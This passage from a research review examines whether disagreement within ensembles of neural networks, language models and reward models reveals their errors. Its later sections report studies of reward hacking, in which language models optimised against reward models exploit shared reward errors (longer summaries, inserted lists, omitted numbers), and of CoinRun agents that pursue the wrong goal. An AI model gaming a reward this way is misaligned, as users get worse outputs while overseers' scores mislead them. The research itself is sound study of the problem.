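A similar failure can occur without unlabelled data. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) examines ensembles whose members are trained together to make their combined prediction accurate. These ensembles generally perform worse than ensembles of separately trained members, because joint training can make members look diverse when they are not. Suppose two networks both predict that a beam will hold 50 tonnes. If one prediction shifts to 40 and the other to 60, their average stays the same and their disagreement grows, although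 neither network has learned anything new about beams.

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* tested disagreement training at a larger scale, using ensembles of five on ImageNet. On slightly corrupted photographs, the members of an ordinary ensemble gave an average of 1.09 different answers per image. Ensembles trained with D-BAT and DivDis gave 1.04, so neither method added disagreement there. All the members used the same pretrained network and trained only its last two layers, which may have left little room for them to differ. An ordinary ensemble with varied training settings also beat both methods when the researchers picked the best single member for each test set.

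The paper's own method, which penalises agreement on hard training examples, produced too much disagreement in one setting. The ensemble's five members gave five different answers to the ordinary validation photographs, so at least four were wrong each time, and the ensemble's accuracy was 1.0%. Yet it was the best of those tested at telling corrupted photographs from clean ones, with an AUC of 0.89 for severe corruption, because its members disagreed slightly more strongly on the corrupted ones. An ensemble can therefore have a good detection score even if disagreement among its members would raise a false alarm on nearly every clean input.

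Another setting of the same method avoided most of this problem. The ensemble's members gave an average of 1.36 different answers per validation photograph and 4.68 per photograph of plants and animals from outside the training classes. Its accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 85.5% for the ordinary ensemble.

### Measuring false alarms

With planted features, an experimenter can measure useful disagreement and false alarms separately:

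$$\text{detection rate} = \Pr[\text{members disagree} \mid \text{features conflict}],$$

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \Pr[\text{members disagree} \mid \text{features agree}].$$

The detection rate is region coverage for the planted features. In the square at a mix rate of 0.5, both D-BAT and DivDis have a detection rate of 100%, but the false alarm rate is 100% for D-BAT and zero for DivDis.

False alarms matter most when conflicts are rare. Suppose the features conflict on 100 of 1,000 inputs, the detection rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 20%. The ensemble then flags 90 conflicting inputs and 180 others, so two thirds of its warnings are false.

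Published accuracies give an upper bound on the number of false alarms, even when nobody has counted them. In a false alarm, two heads disagree on an input where both features give the same answer, so one head must be wrong about its own feature. The share of all inputs with a false alarm therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two heads' error rates. On the original Waterbirds data, ACE's heads had error rates of 7.2% for birds and 9.3% for backgrounds, so at most 16.5% of the photographs produced false alarms. For DivDis the limit is 36.1%. The true figures could be much lower.

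On ordinary tasks, where nobody has planted features, one can count disagreements on held-out examples from the training distribution or look for new inputs that resemble the training data. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, study the critic from *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, which is trained to agree with a classifier on the training distribution and contradict it on a new one. If a group of inputs makes up 10% of both distributions, contradicting the classifier on that group raises disagreement by 10 percentage points on each, so the discrepancy, which is the difference between the two, doesn't change. The objective therefore doesn't favor agreement on that group, and in practice the critic disagrees there more than necessary.

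Mishra and Liu train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. They then weight the reward for disagreement on each new input by the second classifier's predicted probability that the input is new. They report that the resulting estimates of the original classifier's error are tighter and still reliable.

The same second classifier could help count an ensemble's false alarms by picking out new inputs that look like training inputs, so that we can check how often the members disagree on them. This count would miss some false alarms, because an input can look new even when its features don't conflict. A cartoon of a cow on grass looks unlike any training photograph, but the animal and the background both still indicate a cow.

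## Disagreement among networks trained on ordinary tasks

Ordinary photographs and sentences have no planted features to check an ensemble against, so researchers can only train many networks, test them on unfamiliar inputs and record how often their answers differ. If the networks fit the training data about equally well, this rate gives a lower bound on the size of the region where members of their Rashomon set disagree.

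Correct labels can sometimes reveal disagreement that the ensemble missed. If all the networks give the same wrong answer to a new input, and some function in the hypothesis class fits the training data but gives the right answer, then the input is in the disagreement region. But labels can't show how many of the networks' correct answers other consistent functions would contradict, so the total amount of missed disagreement remains unknown.

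### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, studied networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another. They took BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large amount of text, and fine-tuned 100 copies on MNLI, a standard set of labelled sentence pairs. The copies all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

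On new pairs from the same source, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives the accuracy of the 100 copies on five kinds of pair where this shortcut fails. Guessing would score 50%.

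| Kind of sentence | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase, such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The copy that got every swap wrong and the copy that got 66% right must have disagreed on 66% of the swaps, although their scores on ordinary pairs were almost the same. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many local minima that training is equally likely to reach, so small random differences determine where each run ends.

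Training produces some functions only rarely. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers trained 5,000 recurrent networks to combine lookup tables. Only a small number of the networks succeeded on new combinations, and an ensemble of five would probably have contained none of them.

### Stress tests on larger systems

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues looked for the same pattern in systems for photographs, medical images and text. They trained several networks identically except for the random seed, checked that the networks did about equally well on ordinary test data, and then ran stress tests of how each behaved on particular kinds of input.

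Researchers trained 50 networks of a standard design, ResNet-50, on ImageNet photographs. The networks' accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted which networks would do best on the pixelated ones.

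The medical results are weaker but similar. Ten networks that detect eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. A statistical test suggested that the smaller number of images from that camera did not explain the difference. Ten networks that classify skin conditions also varied in accuracy within patient groups defined by skin type. Sampling noise could explain the variation in most of these groups, and D'Amour and colleagues call the result for the one apparent exception exploratory.

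D'Amour and colleagues use variation between seeds to separate two causes of failure. The first is that using a misleading feature improves performance on the training data. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and a network may need to use the ink to get the best possible score on such images. Every well-trained network would then have the same defect. The second cause is that the data are consistent with several solutions, and the seed helps determine which one the network learns. If networks trained identically except for the seed behave differently, the data did not determine that behaviour, but agreement between them could come from either the data or a bias built into training.

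### Why separate seeds differ more than samples around one solution

Training several networks from scratch takes a lot of compute, so researchers have also tried to build ensembles from a single run, by saving the network at several points in training or sampling weights near the final solution. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared these methods with networks trained from separate random starts.

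Training can be described as a search over a loss landscape, where each point is a setting of the weights and its height is the loss. The landscape has many low regions, called modes or basins. In experiments, networks taken from a single run, or sampled around its solution, often had very different weights but made similar predictions. Networks trained from separate random starts reached different modes and made much more varied predictions.

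Fort and colleagues considered disagreement and accuracy together, because adding enough noise to a network's weights makes its predictions differ by making them worse. None of the popular sampling methods they tried produced as much variety as training networks from separate random starts.

Some methods try to reach several basins in one run by repeatedly raising the learning rate to leave a basin and lowering it to settle in another. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes these methods as attempts to imitate deep ensembles. It also cites a finding that if two runs share the early part of training and then use the examples in different orders, the loss usually stays low along the straight line between their final weights. Separate seeds may therefore add the most variety when the runs are separate from the start.

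### The same wrong answers

The ImageNet networks also shared many errors. D'Amour and colleagues tested them on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The ResNet-50 networks averaged 25.9% accuracy, and pairs of them gave the same answer on an average of 49.1% of the photographs. Two networks can't both be right more often than either one is, so on average a pair gave the same wrong answer on at least 23.2% of the photographs.

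The table shows this calculation for all four of D'Amour and colleagues' results. They fine-tuned BiT, a larger network, 30 times from the same weights, which were pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs.

| Networks and photographs | Accuracy | Pairs agree | Same wrong answer | Agreements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.9% | 84.0% | at least 8.1% | at least 10% |
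| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 25.9% | 49.1% | at least 23.2% | at least 47% |
| BiT, ImageNet | 86.2% | 93.6% | at least 7.4% | at least 8% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 52.0% | 74.7% | at least 22.7% | at least 30% |

Pairs of ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet photographs and 16% of ImageNet ones, so disagreement was a useful sign that photographs were unusual. But when two of the networks agreed on an ObjectNet photograph, they were wrong at least nearly half the time. Although BiT was twice as accurate on ObjectNet, the minimum share of photographs on which two networks gave the same wrong answer was almost unchanged.

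Exactly one of two ResNet-50 networks was right on 16% of ImageNet photographs. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 37%. Some photographs are hard for every network, and some may have wrong labels, so not all of the overlap in errors comes from a preference built into training.

The BERT copies also shared mistakes on ordinary sentence pairs. Of 9,815 test pairs, all 100 copies got 6,526 right and 526 wrong. McCoy and colleagues note that some of the 526 have doubtful labels, but others seem to require skills or knowledge the copies lacked, such as counting or how long a forearm is. On the remaining 28% of pairs, some copies were right and others wrong. Any two copies disagreed, on average, on only 6.9% of the test pairs, so an ensemble of two would typically reveal at most a quarter of the disagreement among the 100.

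Networks with different architectures can still share tendencies. Shah and colleagues found that several architectures ignored the same planted features, which they attribute to simplicity bias. Mao and colleagues (2024), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, tracked the predictions of many image classifiers during training. They found that the predictions stayed near a single low-dimensional surface in the space of possible predictions, even when the networks differed in architecture and training method. How close the predictions are depends on the images used to measure them, and networks that make similar predictions on ordinary photographs may still differ on unusual ones.

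### Graph networks that agree as errors grow

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as stretches of road joined at junctions. In the most common kind of graph neural network, each layer updates a node's features by combining them with its neighbours' features. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, trained ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets and found that the members barely disagreed.

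In the classification tasks compared with earlier work, an ensemble gave the correct labels less than 1% more probability than a single network did. Earlier studies, mostly on images, had reported gains of about 20%. The gain over the average member is zero only if all the members give the correct label the same probability, so a small gain means they nearly agree.

Vieira and colleagues then made the test data unlike the training data by testing on the nodes with the most tightly connected neighbourhoods and training on those with the least connected ones. On one regression task, the share of variance the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%. Its likelihood gain over a single network stayed below 3%, so the networks' slight disagreement did not make up for the larger errors.

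When Vieira and colleagues averaged the members' weights into one network, that network generally did worse than a single member, which suggests that the members were not all in one simple basin. Their weights differed, but they computed almost the same function, as with Rügamer's rearranged neurons.

Their explanation is that combining neighbours' features makes predictions smooth across the graph. They measure smoothness by the energy $\mathcal{E}(f)$, the sum of $(f_i - f_j)^2$ over all linked pairs of nodes. If every member fits the labelled nodes exactly and the members' average energy is at most $\rho$, the total variance of their predictions satisfies

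$$V \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the lowest energy of any predictions that fit the labels, and $\lambda$ is larger when the unlabelled nodes are better connected to the labelled ones.

For example, suppose the first and last of three consecutive stretches of road have measured speeds of 0 and 1 on some scale. The smoothest prediction for the middle stretch is 0.5, which gives an energy of $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, and $\lambda$ is 2. If the members' average energy is at most 0.52, the variance is at most 0.01, so their predictions for the middle stretch have a standard deviation of at most 0.1. This bound doesn't depend on the true speed there, so the members would agree just as closely if an accident had stopped the traffic.

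On a real road network, an ensemble of graph networks predicted speeds more accurately than a constant guess, but it was so overconfident that its likelihood was much worse. A Bayesian version of the same kind of network was about as accurate as the ensemble and had a much better likelihood. Smoothing therefore doesn't rule out useful uncertainty, and the ensemble's members agreed more than this kind of network requires. The theory can't explain this difference because it doesn't cover how training leads to one function rather than another within the bound.

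### World models far from their training data

Disagreement within an ensemble also does not always show where the errors are largest. A world model predicts the results of a sequence of actions, so that a planner can compare actions before taking them. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested five separately trained predictors of a simulated cheetah's movements, all of which received their inputs from the same fixed image network.

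Vakalis ranked test cases by how much the predictors disagreed and by how large their errors were. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.678 for actions from a policy that performs the task, which were close to the training data. For random actions it was 0.027, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the starting situation and the later actions were varied separately, the correlation weakened as either moved away from the training data.

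Even with a rank correlation near zero, the predictors may have disagreed widely on all the random actions. Their disagreement could then still show that the whole set was unfamiliar, but not which predictions within it were worst.

One proposed remedy is to add a score for how far an input lies from the training data. This slightly improved the ranking for the first five predictors. Vakalis then applied the same formula to two other families of world model, with three separately trained models in each. Disagreement alone was informative for both families, with rank correlations with error of 0.776 and 0.417, but adding the distance score lowered these to 0.756 and 0.388. The tests covered only one simulated task, so they can't establish how common either pattern is.

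### What each source of variety adds

Changing the random seed ordinarily changes several things at once. To separate them, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. In one pool only the initial weights varied, in another only the order of the examples, in a third only the neurons that dropout switched off, and in a fourth all three. From each pool they kept the networks whose accuracy was within a chosen tolerance of the best.

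On tabular data, varying the initial weights usually left the fewest networks within the tolerance but produced the most disagreement among them. Varying the order of the training data or the dropout left more networks, but they agreed with each other more. Varying everything gave much the same results as varying only the initial weights. The number of networks within the tolerance is therefore a poor measure of coverage.

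In the pools that varied the order or the dropout, every network started from the same random weights, and different starting weights might have given a different result. On images, the sources differed much less. At least two of the retained networks disagreed on up to about half the CIFAR-10 test images, even though accuracy within a pool had a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. All the test data came from the training distribution, so the study doesn't establish which source adds the most disagreement on data from other distributions.

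For language models, pretraining is another source of variety. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times from different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times. They report an F statistic, which compares the variation between pretraining runs with the variation within them. With 20 fine-tunings per run, a standard estimate of the share of variance due to the pretraining seed is

$$\frac{F - 1}{F + 19}.$$

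For accuracy on HANS, $F$ was 4.95, so the pretraining seed accounts for about 16% of the variance and fine-tuning for the rest. For accuracy on a test with added spelling errors, $F$ was 25.11, and the pretraining seed accounts for about 55%. It also accounts for about 26% of the variance in how strongly the networks relied on gender stereotypes about jobs when working out whom a pronoun refers to. These estimates are rough because there were only five pretraining runs, but they suggest that an ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained model can miss much of the variation on some tests and little on others.

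Training settings and model size can matter more than the seed. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports results for BERT models of several sizes, trained on MNLI with two different training programs. The standard-sized model averaged 54% on HANS with the first program and 69% with the second, although its MNLI accuracy was about 84% with both. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.8 and 4 points, respectively. Changing the seed under the first program would therefore rarely, if ever, produce a network that matched the second program's average on HANS. A larger model reached 78% on HANS with the second program. The four smallest sizes stayed close to 50% with either program, so an ensemble of small models would probably not contain a network that does well on HANS, however many seeds it used.

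Varying the training settings also helped the ImageNet ensembles in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*. Resampling the data, however, made the networks of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues perform worse, and it found few of the near-optimal trees in the study by Xin and colleagues. These results come from different tasks and measures, so they don't establish a general ranking of the methods, but they suggest that an ensemble that varies only the seed explores a small part of the functions consistent with its training data.

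### An average can hide a blind spot

Networks that differ only in their random seed can disagree widely on one kind of input and make the same errors on another. On sentences with the subject and object swapped, some pairs of BERT copies disagreed on at least 66% of examples. On passives, such as "The lawyer was visited by the doctor", no copy got more than 4% right. Any two copies therefore disagreed on at most 8% of the passives, and they nearly always gave the same wrong answer.

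Average accuracy on passives is about 1%, so all five networks in an ensemble would be wrong on at least about 95% of them. English speakers can label both ordinary pairs and passives correctly, so some rule handles both. If BERT can represent such a rule, the passives lie in the disagreement region and the ensemble misses nearly all of them. Adding more networks that differ only in their seed would help little, since the best of 100 got only 4% right.

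A single disagreement score for the whole test set would hide this. Suppose half the sentences are swaps, half are passives, and the score is 30%. The members may disagree on 30% of each kind, or on 60% of the swaps and none of the passives. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the ensemble gives some warning about both.

It therefore helps to report disagreement separately for each kind of input. Apicella and colleagues map it for every individual test input. On several of their datasets, most inputs showed almost no disagreement and a small group accounted for most of it. But on this kind of map, a passive sentence that every network gets wrong would look the same as an easy sentence that every network gets right. Telling them apart requires the correct label for the passive, which McCoy and colleagues had only because HANS's designers had thought to include passives.

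## Ensembles of language models and reward models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. Part of this loss is unavoidable, even for the best possible predictor, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next token. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) examines how much of the avoidable loss an ensemble's disagreement can reveal.

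### Splitting the avoidable loss

Let $p$ be the true distribution of the next token in some context and $q$ a model's prediction. Averaged over contexts, the model's loss is

$$L(q) = L_0 + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

where the floor $L_0$ is the unavoidable part. Now combine $S$ members by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities:

$$q_G(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} \log q_s(y)\Big).$$

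The number $Z$ makes the combined probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms shows that the combined loss on any token is the members' average loss plus $\log Z$. Since a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean, $Z$ is at most 1, and combining the members can only lower the loss. If $\bar L$ is the members' average loss, then

$$\bar L - L_0 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log Z]}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{L(q_G) - L_0}_{\text{invisible}}.$$

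The visible part depends only on the members' predictions and is zero when they all agree. The invisible part is the avoidable loss that remains after averaging.

Suppose the next word is either "rain" or "snow", and "rain" has a true probability of 0.9. One member gives "rain" a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.5. Their odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, and the geometric mean is 2 to 1, so the combined prediction gives "rain" a probability of two thirds. The members' avoidable losses are 0.037 and 0.368 nats, which average 0.202. Combining the predictions reduces this to 0.150. The reduction of 0.053 nats is the part of the loss that was visible as disagreement between the members, and it is 26% of their average avoidable loss.

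Disagreement alone doesn't determine what fraction of the avoidable loss is visible. If both members had given "rain" two thirds, the avoidable loss would still be 0.150, but none of it would be visible. And if the true probability had been two thirds, the original pair would disagree as much as before, but all of their avoidable loss would be visible.

The invisible part includes every error that the members share, so it also isn't a direct measure of the consistent functions that an ensemble misses. A small model may be unable to represent a better predictor, in which case no ensemble of models that size could contain one. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues emphasise this limit on capacity, but members can share errors for other reasons.

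### Disagreement shrinks slowly with size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement in 72 groups of public language models. In 28 groups, the models were trained from different seeds. In another 27, they were reruns or differed by small changes to the training recipe, and in the other 17 the differences were larger, such as between two generations of Qwen models. The largest models had 671 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The test passages came from web pages collected in August 2026, so the models were less likely to have trained on them.

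They also trained their own family of character-level language models, with up to 170 million parameters. This let them complete a full training schedule for each amount of data, whereas the published intermediate versions of public models are saved before the schedule ends.

Within each family, disagreement fell with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as $N^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 0.08 and 0.20. Making the models ten times larger therefore reduces disagreement by 17% to 37%. The invisible loss fell faster, with exponents of 0.17 to 0.33, so the same increase in size reduces it by 32% to 53% and raises the visible fraction.

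The table gives this fraction for some of the seed ensembles, calculated from their measured losses and disagreement and assuming an unlimited number of members. An ensemble of three reveals about two thirds as much. The floors are in nats per byte of text.

| Model family | Parameters | Floor of 0.260 | Floor of 0.317 | Floor of 0.334 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 7.2% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
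| Pythia | 405 million | 9.1% | 11.0% | 11.7% |
| DataDecide | 7 million | 4.8% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| DataDecide | 1.3 billion | 8.3% | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| Delphi | 447 million | 7.6% | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| Delphi | 1.9 billion | 8.0% | 10.1% | 10.9% |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 8.7% | 12.6% | 14.4% |

The true floor is unknown, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it from how losses level off as models grow, with a best fit of 0.317 and a lower limit of 0.260. The highest value, 0.334, is the loss of the best model they tested, and the floor can't be higher than that. The last column therefore gives the largest possible visible fractions. Even for the 9.7-billion-parameter Delphi models, at least 85% of the avoidable loss is invisible to the ensemble.

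The rising trend also depends on the floor. If the floor were zero, the Delphi fraction would fall from 4.6% to 3.6% as the models grew. For the public families, the trend reverses at floors below 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the family, but these thresholds are well under the estimated lower limit. Extending the fitted curves to a trillion parameters gives visible fractions of 13% to 33% at the best-fitting floor, so most of the avoidable loss would still be invisible.

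Disagreement can also help locate errors. To test this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model's predictions in place of the unknown true probabilities. For the largest models in four public families, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in avoidable loss between contexts, while the entropy of a single model's prediction explained 10% to 27%. But for the character-level models, entropy explained more at every size. The test can't detect errors that the stronger model shares.

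### Earlier claims that uncertainty collapses

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes a "collapse" of epistemic uncertainty in large models. The simplest case is an ensemble whose members are ensembles. If single networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the averages of independent groups of 16 have a standard deviation of 0.05. Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups of different sizes and compared the groups' averaged predictions on photographs of house numbers, which were unlike the training data. Larger groups disagreed less with each other because averaging hid the disagreement among the networks within each group. The disagreement between groups also became slightly worse at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

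Kirsch suggests that a wide network may do something similar internally by averaging over many neurons. In tests on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less, with about the same accuracy. But their disagreement distinguished digits from pictures of clothing slightly better, so less disagreement doesn't necessarily mean worse detection of unfamiliar inputs. Kirsch acknowledges that the pattern could have other explanations. He also cites the theory of infinitely wide networks, but in that theory trained networks can still differ because traces of their random initial functions remain.

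The language-model results support a gradual decline. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) also found in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that uncertainty estimates from ensembles and Bayesian methods change predictably with model and dataset size. They conclude that even large datasets typically leave meaningful epistemic uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that such estimates capture only the visible part of this uncertainty.

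### Members that share part of their training

To save compute, people often start every member of a language-model ensemble from the same partly or fully trained model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much this reduces disagreement between members. They saved their character-level models at several points in training, then continued from each point with the remaining data in a different order. They compared each continuation with the original run, and used two fully independent runs as a reference.

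If the two runs share the first $b$ units of a total training budget $T$, the fraction of disagreement they lose is approximately

$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

Two runs that share the first half of training disagree about 63% less than independent runs. For the largest model, a pair that shared the first eighth disagreed 31% less, and a pair that shared the first five eighths disagreed 62% less. Extending the formula beyond the measured range suggests that runs sharing 90% of training would disagree about 82% less.

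Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small matrices that are added to them. Pairs of LoRA models that shared the first five eighths of training disagreed only 9% to 18% as much as independently trained pairs. Their combined predictions were also worse than those of a single model that continued training with all its weights unfrozen.

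Penalizing agreement during training raised disagreement between partly shared runs by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but it also made the individual models worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the added benefit of averaging.

These experiments used small models, with one original run and one independent comparison for each size. The continuations also used the same kind of text, whereas fine-tuning usually introduces a new task. But the results agree with D'Amour and colleagues' experiments on BERT, which suggest that an ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained model can miss much of the variation between pretraining runs.

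### Reward models as an objective

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's responses. People compare pairs of responses to a prompt $x$, and the reward model $r$ learns to predict which one they prefer. The usual model of the probability that they prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Developers then use the scores as an objective. They can train a language model to produce high-scoring responses, or generate $n$ responses and return the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-$n$.

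Both methods tend to select responses that the reward model overrates. With enough optimisation, the responses' scores can keep rising while their quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. An ensemble helps if at least one member gives these responses a lower score.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. The five differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. The researchers used a larger reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure the "true" score of any response. They also ran tests with 25% of the preference labels reversed to imitate human disagreement.

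An ensemble of reward models can score a response by the mean of its members' scores, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five members give one response scores of 9, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and give another response 3 each. The first response has the higher mean, 3.4 to 3. The second has the higher lowest score, 3 to 2, and the higher mean minus half the variance, 3 to about −0.5. But if all five members wrongly gave the first response a 9, it would win under every rule.

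Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimisation in best-of-$n$ with up to 12,500 responses when they used the lowest score or the variance penalty. Final performance was about 30% better than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% better when they were noisy. With reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced overoptimisation, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

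### Errors that every reward model shared

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences and also varied the pretraining seed. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task at each size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, responding helpfully in a conversation, and writing factually accurate summaries.

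Scores from different reward models aren't automatically comparable, because training uses only the difference between the scores of two responses. Scores of 3 and 1 from one model represent the same preference as scores of 13 and 11 from another. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that kept the scores for each pair centred near zero.

On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time in the Reddit and conversation tasks. Models rated a chosen response more highly if they shared a pretraining seed with the model that chose it, apparently because they had inherited some of the same errors.

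Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also worked better. When they were used for best-of-$n$ selection on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the original language model 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for a single reward model. The advantage was small for factual summaries, where the members seemed to have learned similar strategies.

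Eisenstein and colleagues examined five kinds of reward hacking that even the more varied ensembles failed to prevent. In the conversation task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the human data contained lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to about 50% for three of the five individual reward models and for their ensemble. Reddit summaries became about twice as long and copied more of the original post. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which made them less likely to contain a false statement but less informative.

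The human data slightly favoured longer Reddit summaries, so part of that error came from the data. Lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected responses, which suggests that a tendency shared by the networks contributed, although people might have preferred lists for certain questions. These tests used the mean of the networks' scores. Using the lowest score did worse overall in the best-of-$n$ tests, so it wasn't an obvious remedy.

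Evaluation models can share these errors too. The larger reward model used to score the results was trained on the same preferences. Evaluation with a separate language model that was not trained on those preferences showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation favours responses on which all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way. An ensemble can therefore improve average quality and still have little region coverage on the responses that matter most.

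### More recent reward ensembles

Later methods often assume that disagreement identifies unreliable rewards. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) includes reward uncertainty in the language model's training objective. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when an agent's ensemble disagrees or when human ratings vary widely.

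Other work tries to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. In some of these ensembles, the members share the entire network except for a final linear layer. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles prevented reward hacking better than these shared-network ensembles did. That comparison is between two resource-saving designs, and the late-branching results suggest that both may lose much of the variety that independent pretraining would provide.

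*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses an ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, each trained on its own random resample of the data, to provide both the reward and the uncertainty estimate. The paper reports that keeping a language model close to its starting point during offline training can make reward hacking worse once online training begins. A response that all three reward models overrate would get a high reward and a low estimated uncertainty.

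### Models from different developers

Another way to add variety is to combine models from different companies, since these models differ in training data and methods as well as seeds. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tests how much their errors overlap on multiple-choice questions, mainly by measuring how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On a four-option question, two models that each picked randomly from the three wrong answers would match a third of the time.

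The study finds that models' errors are correlated, substantially more so for more accurate models and for models with the same developer or base architecture. The accuracy result suggests that stronger models may provide less variety. But good models may converge on some wrong answers because those answers are closer to the truth than others.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors range from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If three forecasters have equally variable errors with a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance by 15%. With a correlation of 0.2 the reduction is 53%, and with independent errors it is 67%.

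These correlations probably overstate how much the models share mistaken beliefs. The error in a yes-or-no forecast depends on the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. If two people forecast coin flips by independently choosing probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their errors will have a correlation of 0.96 because each flip affects both. A comparison with people who answered the same 568 questions would be more informative than a general range for human crowds.

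Both studies show that models from different companies aren't independent checks on one another. Neither study measures coverage of a version space, because the models don't share a training set or a hypothesis class.

### When two goals coincide in training

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin. The standard version always puts the coin at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going to the end always coincide. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on this version and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often went past the coin to the end of the level.

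Varying the coin's position during training reduces the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find coins throughout the level. A modest amount of data that separates the two goals can therefore be enough, provided that developers know they need to collect it.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation") learned to pursue the coin. The agent continued learning on levels where the coin was in other places, but received no reward information there. This shows that a training method can find the intended goal with the help of unlabelled levels, but not how often ordinary training with different random seeds would find it.

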